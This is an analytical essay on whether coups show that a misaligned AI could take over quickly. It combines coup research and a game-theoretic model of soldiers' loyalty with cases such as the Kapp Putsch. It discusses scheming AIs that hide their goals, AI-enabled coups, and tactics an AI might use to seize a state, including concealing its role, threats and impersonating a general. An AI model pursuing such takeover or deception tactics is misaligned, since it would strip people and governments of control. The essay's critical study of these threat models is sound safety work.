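# Where the Coup Analogy for Rapid AI Takeover Holds and Where It Breaks

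## What a coup is and what it is said to show about AI

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the person who governs. In the best-known kind, a few army units occupy important buildings in the capital, an officer announces a new government over the radio, no other unit moves to stop them, and the country has new rulers. It can be over in hours, often without bloodshed. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) warn that if a small group can take over a country so quickly, an AI system with its own goals might be able to do it too.

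Whether that follows depends on what made the coups work. A successful coup leader takes over an existing army, staffed ministries, and a population used to obeying whoever governs. An AI may or may not be able to do the same.

### What counts as a coup

*Coup d'État* (2016) is the revised edition of a 1968 handbook by the strategist Edward Luttwak that has influenced most later thinking about coups. It defines a coup as "the infiltration of a small but critical segment of the state apparatus", which the plotters then use to displace the government from its control of the rest. The state apparatus is the armed forces, police, ministries and public services through which a government acts. The plotters do not have to fight for the tax offices and provincial garrisons, because these keep working under the new rulers.

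Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, a study of how the Saudi, Iraqi and Syrian regimes protected themselves, draws two stages of a coup from Luttwak's book. A small group seizes power, and then the rest of the government and the population accept the new authorities. Both stages happen rapidly. Without the second, the plotters control only a few buildings and a radio station, though retellings of coups tend to focus on the first.

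Political scientists who want to count coups need a stricter rule. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) compared the definitions in 14 earlier studies and defined a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military, or by other elites within the state apparatus, to unseat the sitting chief executive. The attempt succeeds if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The 1991 Soviet coup therefore counts as a failure, because the plotters deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne concede that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but researchers can check whether it was met, unlike the plotters' true intentions. They still maintain their dataset under this definition and have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

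Each part of this rule excludes some events. The perpetrators must be insiders, so revolutions and civil wars do not count, because large parts of the population carry them out. Conquest does not count either, as when the Tanzanian army drove Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979. The overthrow of Mohammad Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 does count, despite the CIA's influence, because Iranians carried it out. The target must be the chief executive, so a revolt by Nepalese police over their food rations was only a mutiny. The attempt must be overt, so plots and rumours, which governments have reasons to invent, do not count. Even specialists blur these distinctions. When Powell and Thyne checked earlier lists of coups, they removed 153 episodes of insurgent fighting, 43 popular protests and 18 interventions by foreign governments or mercenaries.

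They also excluded 52 self-coups, in which a leader who already holds office takes powers that the constitution denies him. The exclusion matters for AI because writers on AI often use "coup" for both kinds of event. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, the researcher Tom Davidson distinguishes military coups from "executive coups", in which a head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and removes one check after another until the old legal order is gone. His main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020, though nobody can name the day it changed. Venezuela therefore doesn't support the idea of a takeover in hours, which has to rest on abrupt coups alone.

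### Misaligned AI, AI takeover and AI-enabled coups

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities (2026)* distinguishes several meanings of "alignment" in the research literature. The one relevant to coups is what the paper calls "takeover avoidance", under which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. People who worry about this kind of misalignment argue that such a system would have an incentive to hide its true objective until humans could no longer interfere.

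In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the term "schemers" for AIs that perform well in training specifically to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25% chance that a system would be a schemer if it were goal-directed, aware of its own situation, somewhat more capable than humans, and trained with standard methods. A schemer is much like a disloyal colonel who does the job well while waiting to act. They are alike in motive and concealment, but this leaves open whether anyone would follow the schemer once it acted.

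In an AI takeover, AI systems disempower humanity as a whole and act for goals of their own, whereas in an AI-enabled coup, humans use AI to seize power for themselves and are in charge at the end. The fullest treatment of such coups is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research institute Forethought. They expect the danger to come mainly from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar list and adds foreign enemies who might capture an automated army through a cyber-attack. The would-be ruler in these cases is a human who uses or captures AI, often someone with a high office and a lawful claim to give at least some orders.

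A human coup can turn into an AI takeover. Davidson and colleagues note that plotters might unwittingly rely on AI systems that only pretend to share their aims. Such a coup could succeed until the systems took power from the plotters. Until then, the country would have a human ruler who gave speeches and signed decrees. Whether to call this a human coup or the first stage of an AI takeover would depend on whether the ruler could overrule the AI systems or they could overrule the ruler. Both dangers may also start inside AI companies. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them. It describes how a scheming AI could escape control there, and how an undetected build-up of power could disrupt democratic institutions.

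A coup by a general using AI and a takeover by AI alone may share a starting point, but that does not make them equally easy to carry out. The general still has rank, a place in the chain of command, and troops who recognize him or her. An AI acting without a general would need a substitute for these advantages.

### Who draws the analogy

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) makes the most explicit use of a coup as a precedent for AI takeover. It maps six kinds of catastrophe step by step from hazard to harm and gives each a historical parallel. One is "sudden loss of control", which Chin treats as another name for AI takeover. In this scenario, an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, that is, far more capable than any human, and acts in ways that end in catastrophe. Chin says that arguments for this scenario usually do not explain how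 the disaster would physically happen. This gap partly explains the appeal of a precedent.

Chin's precedent is the coup in Chile on 11 September 1973, when the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, Allende's coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections, up from 36% in 1970, but this support did not protect him once the military turned against him. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly tortured tens of thousands of people and killed thousands. For Chin, the coup illustrates how an established system can quickly lose control to a powerful entity with misaligned objectives, and how hard that is to prevent or reverse. Chin concedes that humans carried out the whole coup, but answers that a sufficiently autonomous AI might conceivably orchestrate something similar through remote coordination.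 Chin adds that the danger would be greater if the AI gave as little warning as a human conspiracy and gained power faster.

Chile shows that a constitutional order can collapse in a day, but it is weak support for the rest. The "entity" that took control was the country's own armed forces, which were hardly a small group and already had the weapons, the bases and the habit of command. Chin's worked pathway for sudden loss of control, which follows a fictional scenario, also ends in human extinction, whereas the Chilean officers wanted to govern the country and needed Chileans to run it. An actor that wants to rule people faces different obstacles from one that wants to be rid of them.

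The Forethought team drew a second link between coups and AI takeover. In a summary that accompanied their report, they wrote that the threat models for AI takeover and AI-enabled coups are quite similar, and that the report's concrete coup scenarios apply to AI takeover largely unchanged. They added that many of the same safeguards would help against both, such as audits for hidden objectives, monitoring of what AI systems do, and strong information security. The point about safeguards seems right, because detecting an AI's hidden loyalty to a chief executive would take much the same work as detecting a hidden goal of its own.

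It is less clear that the scenarios carry over to a takeover by AI itself. Davidson and colleagues illustrate their report with several short stories of AI-enabled coups, and in every one humans end up in power: a project leader, a president, a company chief, a group of officers. If the AI kept power for itself, each story would need a different ending. That ending might be easy to write, perhaps because robots have replaced the army by then and no one's consent matters, but this claim about robots would need its own evidence.

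### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the argument from coups to rapid AI takeover looks like this:

1. Small groups of insiders have seized whole states within hours or days, against forces many times their size.
2. They did not have to overpower the rest of the state, because the soldiers and officials outside the plot stood aside and then worked for the new rulers.
3. A sufficiently capable misaligned AI could take the place of such a group and get the same result. (This is the step that needs defence.)
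4. So a misaligned AI could seize a state within hours or days.
5. Control of a leading state would be enough, or nearly enough, to disempower humanity as a whole.
6. So a rapid AI takeover is possible.

The analogy starts from the historical claim that a small force can overthrow a government, which is sound as a claim about what is possible. Davidson and colleagues, drawing on the political scientist Erica De Bruin, cite the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten soldiers who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But many other attempts fail, and people have read too much into the successes before. Quinlivan writes that Luttwak's book left the impression that coups are relatively easy, and that much of the commentary on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War rested on this impression. Many observers expected the Iraqi army to topple Saddam Hussein, but eight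 years later he was still in power, protected by rival security services and parallel armies designed to prevent a coup.

The claim that plotters win without overpowering the state also has good support. The political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory is that they win because soldiers side with whoever they expect to win. Coups are relevant to AI only because plotters can succeed without superior force. If they had won by superior force, we would learn only that strong armies beat weak ones.

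Past coups give no support for extending the analogy from one state to all of humanity, since a coup unseats one government and leaves every other in place. Davidson and colleagues argue that the leaders of a coup in the country at the frontier of AI development could go on to control the rest of the world, because very rapid AI progress might give that country extreme dominance. They may be right, but the coup itself would only give its leaders control of that country, and their power over the rest of the world would come from the technology.

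The remaining step is to substitute an AI for the insiders. Chin defends this by saying that remote orchestration is conceivable, which is true but weak support. Under Powell and Thyne's definition, an AI that ran on a private company's servers and moved against the government from there would be an outsider, like the Tanzanian army in 1979, so the event would not be a coup. An AI that already ran part of a defence ministry would fit the definition better, though it is a stretch to call software a member of the elite. In either case, we have to ask what the insiders contributed and whether an AI could contribute it too.

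### Five conditions and three answers

A coup needs five things, which one can largely read off the accounts above:

1. A foothold inside the state. The plotters already command or control the small but critical part from which they act.
2. An expectation of victory. Soldiers outside the plot come to believe that it will succeed, and so do not resist.
3. Continued obedience. The people who staff the rest of the state keep carrying out orders, although the orders now come from someone else.
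4. Acceptance. The population, the other centres of power in the country and in time foreign governments treat the new rulers as the government. Davidson, in the AXRP interview, mentions a military regime in Ghana that met such widespread dissatisfaction that it handed power back to a more democratic one.
5. A working state to inherit. The day after the coup there are still courts, tax revenues and electricity.

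An AI might get past each condition in one of three ways. First, it might meet the condition much as human plotters do. A system that could convince officers that their colleagues had already changed sides would be using a new method to create the same expectation of victory that they rely on. Second, it might replace whatever the condition supplies. Davidson argues that the soldiers in Ghana had to give way because the country could not function without the rest of society, but that sufficiently powerful AI might replace those people with automated substitutes. Third, it might not need the condition at all. In Chin's extinction pathway, no humans remain whose acceptance the AI would need.

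The history of coups is evidence for only one of the three answers, so it matters which one an argument relies on. If an AI meets a condition the way plotters met it, the record of failed and successful coups applies directly. If the AI replaces the soldiers or the officials, the event begins to look like conquest by a foreign army, and the case of the sixty men in Dahomey is little evidence about it. The relevant evidence is then what machines can do, how many of them there are, and who controls them. If the AI has no use for a condition, the analogy no longer applies there, and the conclusion, though it might still be true, needs support from something other than coups.

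The answer may differ across the five conditions. A foothold may be the easiest condition for an AI to meet, since governments might install the system themselves, while acceptance as a ruler may be among the hardest. The answers can differ as long as they are consistent with each other. An AI that avoids the need for acceptance by killing the population cannot also rely on the engineers who keep its power stations running. It would first need machines that could do the engineers' work.

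## How a small force wins: expectations inside the army

Sixty soldiers cannot beat an army in a fight, so when they depose a president, as in Dahomey in 1967, the rest of the army must have let them. The fullest explanation of why armies do this is Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Earlier scholars had mostly studied why coups start and what they lead to, while Singh studied why some succeed and others fail once they are under way. He argues that soldiers side with whoever they expect to win. If he is right, an AI with few forces of its own might still win over an army, provided it could make the soldiers expect its victory.

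### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh compares three ways of understanding a coup. One treats it as a small battle, won by the side with more secrecy, speed and tactical skill. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review by a historian of military revolts in Germany and Japan, associates this view with Luttwak's handbook. Singh objects that the two sides in a coup belong to the same country and both hope to govern it afterwards, so they are reluctant to use much force. A side that starts losing usually surrenders or flees.

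Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had fought for and against the government in several coups, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They were thinking of their own interests and of the soldiers under their command, and both were reasons to join the likely winner. These interviews point away from the view of a coup as a violent election, in which each officer backs the side he agrees with. Orbach heard a prominent historian describe the plot against Hitler of 20 July 1944 in this way, as the last ballot in Nazi Germany, in which only the generals voted and almost all of them chose Hitler.

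Singh prefers to treat a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. A simple example is deciding which side of the road to drive on. According to political scientist Beth Rabinowitz's review in The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh uses a standard version called the "battle of the sexes". Two people want to spend an evening together but prefer different entertainments, and each would rather go along with the other's choice than go out alone. Officers in a coup may likewise prefer the government or the rebels, but they care more about ending up on the same side as the rest of the army.

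Officers have two reasons to back the side they expect to win. The losers of a coup may be imprisoned or shot, and a divided army may start a civil war. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), a podcast interview, Singh says that the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of a coup that neither side could finish, haunts military officers. Some officers say they backed the side that was starting to win, although they preferred the other, because they thought stability mattered more than their own politics.

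This theory explains several facts that the other two theories leave puzzling. Most coups involve little bloodshed, although both sides have plenty of weapons. Unpopular plotters sometimes win and popular ones sometimes lose. Plotters also go to great trouble to capture places of no military value, such as the parliament building and the radio station.

### Making a fact

In Singh's account, the plotters' main task is to make their victory look as if it has already happened. He calls this "making a fact". Sutton (2016), in a review that shares the book's title, *Seizing Power*, explains it as a bluff in which the plotters persuade senior officers that most of the army has already joined them. The officers then join to avoid being on the losing side, which makes the plotters' claim true.

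The bluff can fail even if every officer hears the claim. If every colonel receives a private message saying that the army supports the coup, each may still wonder whether the others received it and believed it. A national broadcast removes much of this doubt, because everyone who hears it knows that the others are hearing it too. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Singh takes this idea largely from the political scientist Michael Chwe, as a review on the political science site Good Authority points out. The idea also explains Singh's caution about social media. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, a radio interview about the failed 2016 coup in Turkey, he says that Twitter spreads information very well but spreads it privately.

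The content of the broadcast matters as much as its reach. Singh argues that plotters waste their airtime when they explain why their cause is just, because the listening officers want to know who is winning. He cites Hugo Chávez's failed coup in Venezuela, which had widespread support but whose leaders conveyed a garbled message. It also matters who speaks. A general who announces on television that he is taking charge is risking his life, so viewers infer that he expects to succeed. In Turkey, the plotters had a newsreader read an anonymous statement, which Singh thought lacked credibility. A credible broadcast can also stop a coup. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose the plotters, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating them.

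Davidson uses Singh's theory to explain how one-tenth of an army can prevail. His interviewer on AXRP had objected that someone with a third of the army ought to lose to someone with two-thirds. Davidson agrees, provided the larger group has common knowledge that it is on the government's side, but usually it doesn't. Most soldiers just assume that the president is in charge. Then a tenth of the army storms the important buildings, intimidates the main commanders into silence and announces on the radio that the army supports the new leader. Soldiers who still favour the president hear no one contradict this. They cannot safely ask one another what they think, because speaking up may mark them as enemies of the new regime. So they go along with a government that most of the army likes less than the old one.

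A single meeting is sometimes enough to convince commanders that a coup has the army's support. Davidson describes a common tactic in which the plotters assemble the senior commanders and tell them that everyone present has already agreed to the coup. Some may have agreed, while others may have given vague answers when someone sounded them out. When nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as confirmation.

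A stronger side can also lose this way. The senior Soviet commanders supported the August 1991 coup, and the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who led the resistance. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's analysis, Yeltsin's side spread the story that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, called off their attack on the parliament at the last moment, and soon lost power.

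### How far the evidence goes

About half of the 471 coup attempts in Singh's data (238) succeeded. Like Powell and Thyne, he counts a coup as successful only if it lasts at least a week, but he also requires the new government to be substantively different, as Anderson notes in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016). Singh sorts the attempts by whether their leaders came from the top ranks (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels, who command the fighting units) or the bottom (everyone up to captain). Attempts led by higher ranks were more likely to succeed. Generals can use their connections and influence to make a coup look as if it has already succeeded, whereas a captain who announces that the army has changed sides is much harder to believe.

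In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) studied 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and classified the leaders by political position as well as rank. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for other officers. Albrecht and colleagues think this supports Singh's explanation. Sutton points out a simpler explanation, which is that senior officers control more troops and weapons. The statistics can't settle which explanation is right, because senior officers also have more influence. The Soviet case favours Singh's, because the side with more tanks lost, but it is only one case.

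Singh's other statistical finding is that coups are more likely to succeed where earlier ones did. He takes this as further evidence that soldiers judge a coup by its prospects. Rabinowitz is not convinced. She argues that if a respected new leader is in charge, soldiers can easily blame the earlier failures on the incompetence of the earlier plotters. She also thinks one of Singh's own cases is evidence against his view. In Ghana in 1967, plotters gained control of the messaging and discouraged senior officers from opposing them, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters anyway.

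The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is a harder test because it happened after the book came out. Orbach argues that the plotters did what Singh would have recommended by occupying a major television station and broadcasting to the nation. Singh replies, in effect, that they did it badly, because they had no recognisable leader on screen and failed to shut down CNN Türk in time. President Erdoğan appeared on that channel by video call and urged people to go out and resist. The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed* describes millions taking to the streets, some standing on tanks. Singh's criticisms of the plotters are reasonable, but if every failure can be blamed afterwards on some flaw in the broadcast, his theory becomes very hard to refute. The crowds are also awkward for his view that street protests are unlikely to stop a coup and that civilians hardly matter unless they can influence officers.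 The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* finds that virtually every successful coup of the past two decades had some support outside the military, but its figures leave out failed coups, so they can't show that this support made the difference.

Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Orbach suspects that Singh's conclusions reflect conditions there. He especially doubts that ideology is unimportant, and he supports this doubt with two cases from before 1950. On 20 July 1944, the German plotters assured other officers that the whole army had joined them, and for a few hours this had some effect. But both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow anyone against Hitler while he lived. Once officers learned that he had survived, the assurances lost credibility, and even supporters deserted. In Tokyo in February 1936,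 undecided officers were beginning to think that the rebels might win until the emperor, whom the rebels themselves regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down.

Expectations decided both of these cases, so I would not read them as refuting Singh. They also show that soldiers' convictions can fix those expectations in advance. When everyone knows that the army reveres Hitler or the emperor, everyone also knows how the army will choose, and a radio announcement cannot change that. Anderson makes a related point about whole societies. He argues that soldiers and civilians in a country used to bloodless coups will understand a coup quite differently from people in a country like Chile in 1973, where it was an utter break with legitimacy.

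### The game in numbers

A simple game shows how expectations and convictions interact. Its numbers are illustrative, and it is simpler than Singh's game. A soldier must either join the coup or stay loyal to the government. He gets 1 for backing the winner and −L for backing the loser, where L stands for prison or worse. He gets an extra d for staying loyal, whoever wins, because he prefers the government or took an oath to it.

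| | The coup succeeds | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| The soldier joins | 1 | −L |
| The soldier stays loyal | d − L | 1 + d |

Let p be the chance of success that the soldier gives the coup. Joining is then worth p − L(1 − p) on average, and staying loyal is worth (1 − p) − Lp + d. Joining is better when

p > 1/2 + d/(2(1 + L)).

If L is 4 and d is 1, the threshold is 0.6. The soldier prefers the government but will desert it once he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of succeeding.

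That chance depends on the other soldiers. Suppose they all have the same preferences, and the coup's chance of success, p, equals the share of the army that joins. Their expectations are then self-fulfilling. If they all expect nobody to join, p is 0 and nobody joins, but if they all expect everybody to join, p is 1 and everybody does. Plotters with only a tenth of the army can therefore succeed if they convince the rest that they have seven-tenths, because the rest will then join. This is a simplified version of Davidson's argument, and it works even though every soldier outside the plot would have preferred the government to survive.

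If d rises to 8 while L stays at 4, the threshold becomes 1.3, which no probability can reach. Even a soldier who is certain that the coup will succeed gets 1 from joining and 4 from staying loyal, so no announcement can persuade him to join. This happens whenever d is greater than 1 + L. In the first case the plotters had to move the army from one stable outcome to another, but here loyalty is the only stable outcome.

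Harsher punishment can bring it back. If the punishment, L, rises to 19 while the soldier's attachment to the government, d, stays at 8, the threshold falls to 0.7. This is because staying loyal to a government that falls now gives him a payoff of −11.

### Putting an AI in the plotters' place

Suppose an AI openly asked soldiers to help it depose their government. Many soldiers who would accept a general they disliked might refuse to serve a machine at all. In the game, this aversion raises d. We can't learn from the game whether d would rise to 8 or only to 2, because that depends on how people would actually behave. But the record of human coups comes mostly from situations in which soldiers could accept either side, so we should be careful about extending it to one in which they perhaps could not.

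The AI might use threats to raise L. The formula understates how much this could help because it uses the same L for both sides, as if the government always matched the AI's threats. If the AI threatened a loss of 19 and the government could still impose only 4, the threshold with d at 8 would be 0.52. But a soldier has to fear the AI's punishment only if the AI wins, so the threat has little force until he thinks the AI might win. A very violent start could also backfire. Singh says that the stronger the plotters are, the more orderly and bloodless the coup is, so officers may take heavy violence as a sign of weakness.

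The AI could instead hide that it was behind the coup. If soldiers thought they were joining an ordinary faction of officers, d would fall back to about 1 and the threshold to 0.6. This seems to me the most plausible way for an AI to use human plotters' method. But the AI has no rank and no face to show on television, and the Turkish case suggests that an anonymous statement persuades few officers. The AI would need a real general to speak for it, or a convincing imitation of one, and the general being imitated might appear on another channel and deny making the statement.

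The AI would also have to keep its role secret until the coup was over. Suppose a soldier's d is 1 if humans are behind the coup and 8 if an AI is. If he thinks the two are equally likely, his d averages 4.5 and his threshold is 0.95. If he puts the chance of an AI at 60%, his threshold is above 1. So a rumour that an AI was behind the coup could be enough to stop it, and soldiers who had already joined might change sides again. Governments facing human plotters would have a reason to spread the same rumour.

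An AI might be much better than any junta at persuading people one at a time, because it could send each officer a message suited to that officer's fears and ambitions. But Singh's theory gives a reason to doubt that private messages are enough. An officer whom the AI had persuaded would still have to guess what the others had heard. The AI would need a public event that all the officers knew the others had seen, and the government could respond to that event. Orbach expects that in future coups neither side will be able to silence the other, and that the winner will be the side that can make the other's news look fake. An AI could be good at this, but so could a government with its own AI systems.

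### Could soldiers ever expect an AI to win?

The AI would face a further difficulty even if most soldiers had no strong objection to serving it. A soldier whose d is only 1 would join if he thought the AI had a better than 60% chance of winning. But if he believes that the other soldiers would never serve a machine, he puts its chance near zero and stays loyal. If every soldier reasons this way, the AI gets no support, although each of them was privately willing to give it. Soldiers' ignorance of what the others think, which helps human plotters, would here protect the government. The closest historical parallel is Germany in 1944, where the plotters could not sustain their claims of support because everyone assumed that the army would not turn against Hitler while he lived.

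Still, this expectation can change. If d is below 1 + L for most soldiers, the army could in principle side with an AI, as armies have sided with unpopular colonels. A unit publicly seen taking orders from the AI might start the change, or it might come after years in which officers routinely received most of their orders through AI systems and nobody thought it strange.

Soldiers might also expect the AI to win without their help. If it already controlled a large force of armed machines, or could plainly defeat the army in some other way, its chance of success would no longer depend on how many soldiers joined. They might then give in even if each expected the others to refuse. But the AI would then be relying on its force, whereas the coup in Dahomey relied on a bluff.

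The game so far also omits the option of staying in barracks, which soldiers in real coups often do. Suppose that this is worth 0 whoever wins. The soldier's reason for disliking the coup now matters. If his d of 8 is purely a distaste for serving a machine, he can avoid serving it by doing nothing. With L at 4, he will fight for the government only if he gives the AI less than a 20% chance of winning, and with L at 19, less than 5%. If instead he values defending the government at 8, then with L at 4 he will fight even when he is sure to lose. An army full of soldiers who would never serve an AI might therefore still fail to resist one. The AI would not need to be popular with these soldiers, but it would need some force of its own to seize the capital while they waited, and officials and soldiers who would carry out its orders afterwards.

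### What the model leaves out

The game's most important omission is what soldiers expect the AI to do after it wins. The game assumes that backing the winner has a payoff of 1. This is usually reasonable for a human coup, because the new rulers will need an army and have reason to treat their supporters well. An AI might need its human supporters only until it could replace them. If soldiers believed that a victorious AI would treat its helpers as badly as its enemies, they would expect to lose L by joining whether it won or lost, and would do better to stay loyal at any value of p. The expectation of victory, which human plotters work hard to create, would then give soldiers no reason to join.

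It is hard to say how strong this fear would be. Officers can often use earlier coups to guess who will win and how the winners will behave, but they would have no earlier AI takeover to go by. Some might trust the AI's promises, especially if it had served them well for years. Others might expect it to win regardless and hope for better treatment if they helped. In the model, all soldiers are also alike, but in a real army a few with a low d, or a grudge against the government, might join early and make victory look more likely to the rest. An AI able to find those few could get further than the average soldier's attitude suggests, although it would still have to convince the others that its supporters were more than a few.

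## Whether officials and soldiers would obey an AI

Coup leaders who have the army on their side still need officials, police and engineers to keep the country running. They usually get this cooperation without asking each person for it. Whether an AI would get it too depends on why these people keep working after a coup.

### Why staff keep working after a coup

On the morning after a coup, a clerk in a pensions office goes to work partly out of habit. Nobody has asked her to endorse the new government, and her work is the same as it was the day before. Chester Barnard, an American telephone executive, wrote in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) that every employee has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders she will carry out without asking whether the person giving them has the authority. Nearly all the orders given in a pensions office fall inside this zone.

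The civil servant also wants her salary, which the new rulers control, and she may fear what happens to people who stay at home. She believes that her orders come from the proper office, because her head of department and the permanent secretary above him are the same as before. Only the minister is new. Even if she despises the minister, she may still regard the department's orders as binding.

Officials and soldiers could keep obeying out of habit and for their pay if an AI kept the routine going and the salaries arriving. Fear is harder for an AI to use, because the people who carry out the punishments must also obey it. Whether a clerk thinks an order comes from the proper office depends on how it reaches her and who she thinks sent it.

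### Power as other people's compliance

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued around 1550, in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and that his subjects supply the rest. He wrote that they could bring the tyrant down without fighting, because he would fall like a statue without its pedestal if they stopped supporting him. La Boétie thought custom was the main reason they kept serving. He also described a chain of people who profit from the tyranny, in which half a dozen men close to the ruler have six hundred under them, and the six hundred have six thousand.

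David Hume made the argument more precise in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that because the governed always outnumber their governors, rulers have only opinion to support them. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his guards by their opinion. On this view, a ruler who uses force needs fewer people to obey willingly, but always needs some.

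In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber defined domination as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. Any large government needs an administrative staff, and Weber thought that custom and pay were too weak to hold one together unless its members also believed the government was legitimate. Officials in a modern state owe obedience to rules and offices, and to the person in charge only because that person holds office under the rules. This makes the administration easy to take over. Weber observed that an occupying enemy needs to replace only the top officials, and he thought this was why coups had taken the place of revolutions in France.

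Gene Sharp, an American political scientist, turned the theory into advice for resisters. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) he argued that a ruler's authority, labour, skills, materials and even ability to punish all come from people who could withhold them. Weber's account explains why a coup can take over a working state, but on Sharp's argument the state's staff can still refuse to serve the new rulers.

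Critics object that terror and outside force can hold down a population that does not consent. Terror makes refusal dangerous for whoever refuses first, so millions of people who all want to stop obeying may never do so together. Outside force works because the troops do not depend on the people they control. When the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the population refused to cooperate with remarkable unity, and the invaders failed to install the government they had planned. But their troops stayed, and by April 1969 the country had a leader acceptable to Moscow.

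This objection refutes the strongest version of the theory, that no ruler can survive without the consent of the ruled. It does not refute Hume's version, because the Soviet soldiers in Prague still obeyed their own officers. Every human ruler has needed the willing obedience of somebody. An AI without machines to fight and administer for it would need the willing obedience of human soldiers and officials.

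### The Kapp Putsch of 1920

The classic case of plotters who won over the army and then could not govern comes from Germany. The Treaty of Versailles obliged the government to cut its army to 100,000 men, and the government also planned to dissolve many of the Freikorps, volunteer units made up largely of returning soldiers. On 29 February 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered two of the strongest to disband. One was the Marinebrigade Ehrhardt, an elite force of 5,000 to 6,000 men stationed near Berlin. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops in and around the capital, declared he would not accept its loss.

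On 10 March Lüttwitz went to President Friedrich Ebert and demanded new elections, supreme command of the army and the survival of the brigade. Ebert and Noske refused. The next day Lüttwitz asked the brigade's commander, Hermann Ehrhardt, how soon he could occupy Berlin. He waited until after that to tell his civilian allies to be ready to take over the government on 13 March. One of them, Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant from East Prussia, gave the putsch (the German word for a coup) its name.

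The brigade set off on the night of 12 March. Noske asked the senior commanders to defend the government buildings, and all but two refused to order their men to shoot. General Hans von Seeckt reportedly told him that troops do not fire on troops. Most of the cabinet fled soon after six in the morning, ten minutes before the brigade reached the Brandenburg Gate. Ebert and the Social Democratic ministers left a call for a general strike. Kapp moved into the chancellery and declared himself chancellor. The troops and security police in Berlin accepted him, as did the navy and the army commands in the eastern provinces. Most commanders elsewhere sympathised but waited.

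Kapp could not find people to govern with, even though nobody with weapons was going to resist him. By Singh's theory, the hard part was over. Several well-known conservatives turned down posts in his cabinet. The eastern bureaucracy obeyed him, but many senior officials elsewhere waited, though they privately sympathised with him. In Sharp's account, the central bank refused Kapp ten million marks because no authorised official had signed the request. Its staff could refuse him by applying the rule about signatures, without taking up arms or making a speech.

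The strike began in Berlin on 14 March and spread across the country the next day, with up to 12 million people taking part. The capital lost gas, water, electricity and newspapers, and rank-and-file civil servants joined the strike. Army units in Berlin could communicate only by courier. Kapp promised elections and then threatened strikers with death, but the strike continued. He gave up on 17 March, four days after taking the chancellery. Lüttwitz tried to continue as military dictator, but his commanders deserted him and he resigned the next day. Under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, the putsch counts as a failed coup.

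Non-cooperation was only one cause of the putsch's failure. The plotters had given their civilian government only two days to prepare, and party leaders in Berlin negotiated their departure by offering elections and an amnesty. The strikers also had advantages that people under an AI might lack. Large unions organised them, they could stay loyal to a lawful government, by then in Stuttgart, and Kapp needed the work they were refusing to do. The strike also left the troops armed. As the brigade marched out of Berlin, it fired on a hostile crowd and killed twelve people. In the Ruhr, where the strike grew into an armed workers' rising, government troops killed more than a thousand rebels.

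Even so, the putsch suggests that an AI giving orders openly would struggle to get them obeyed. Kapp had a famous general beside him, an army that would not fight him and many officials who shared his politics, and he still could not get the gasworks to run. An AI would probably start with less goodwill than Kapp had. But the clerks and gasworkers refused because they knew who was giving the orders. If Kapp had been able to issue his orders under Ebert's signature, many of them would have gone to work as usual.

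### South Korea, December 2024

Officials and soldiers may not fully obey even a genuine order from a lawful leader. Late on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television, but it lasted only hours. He was the lawful head of state, so the declaration was closer to a self-coup than to a coup. Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the decree (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

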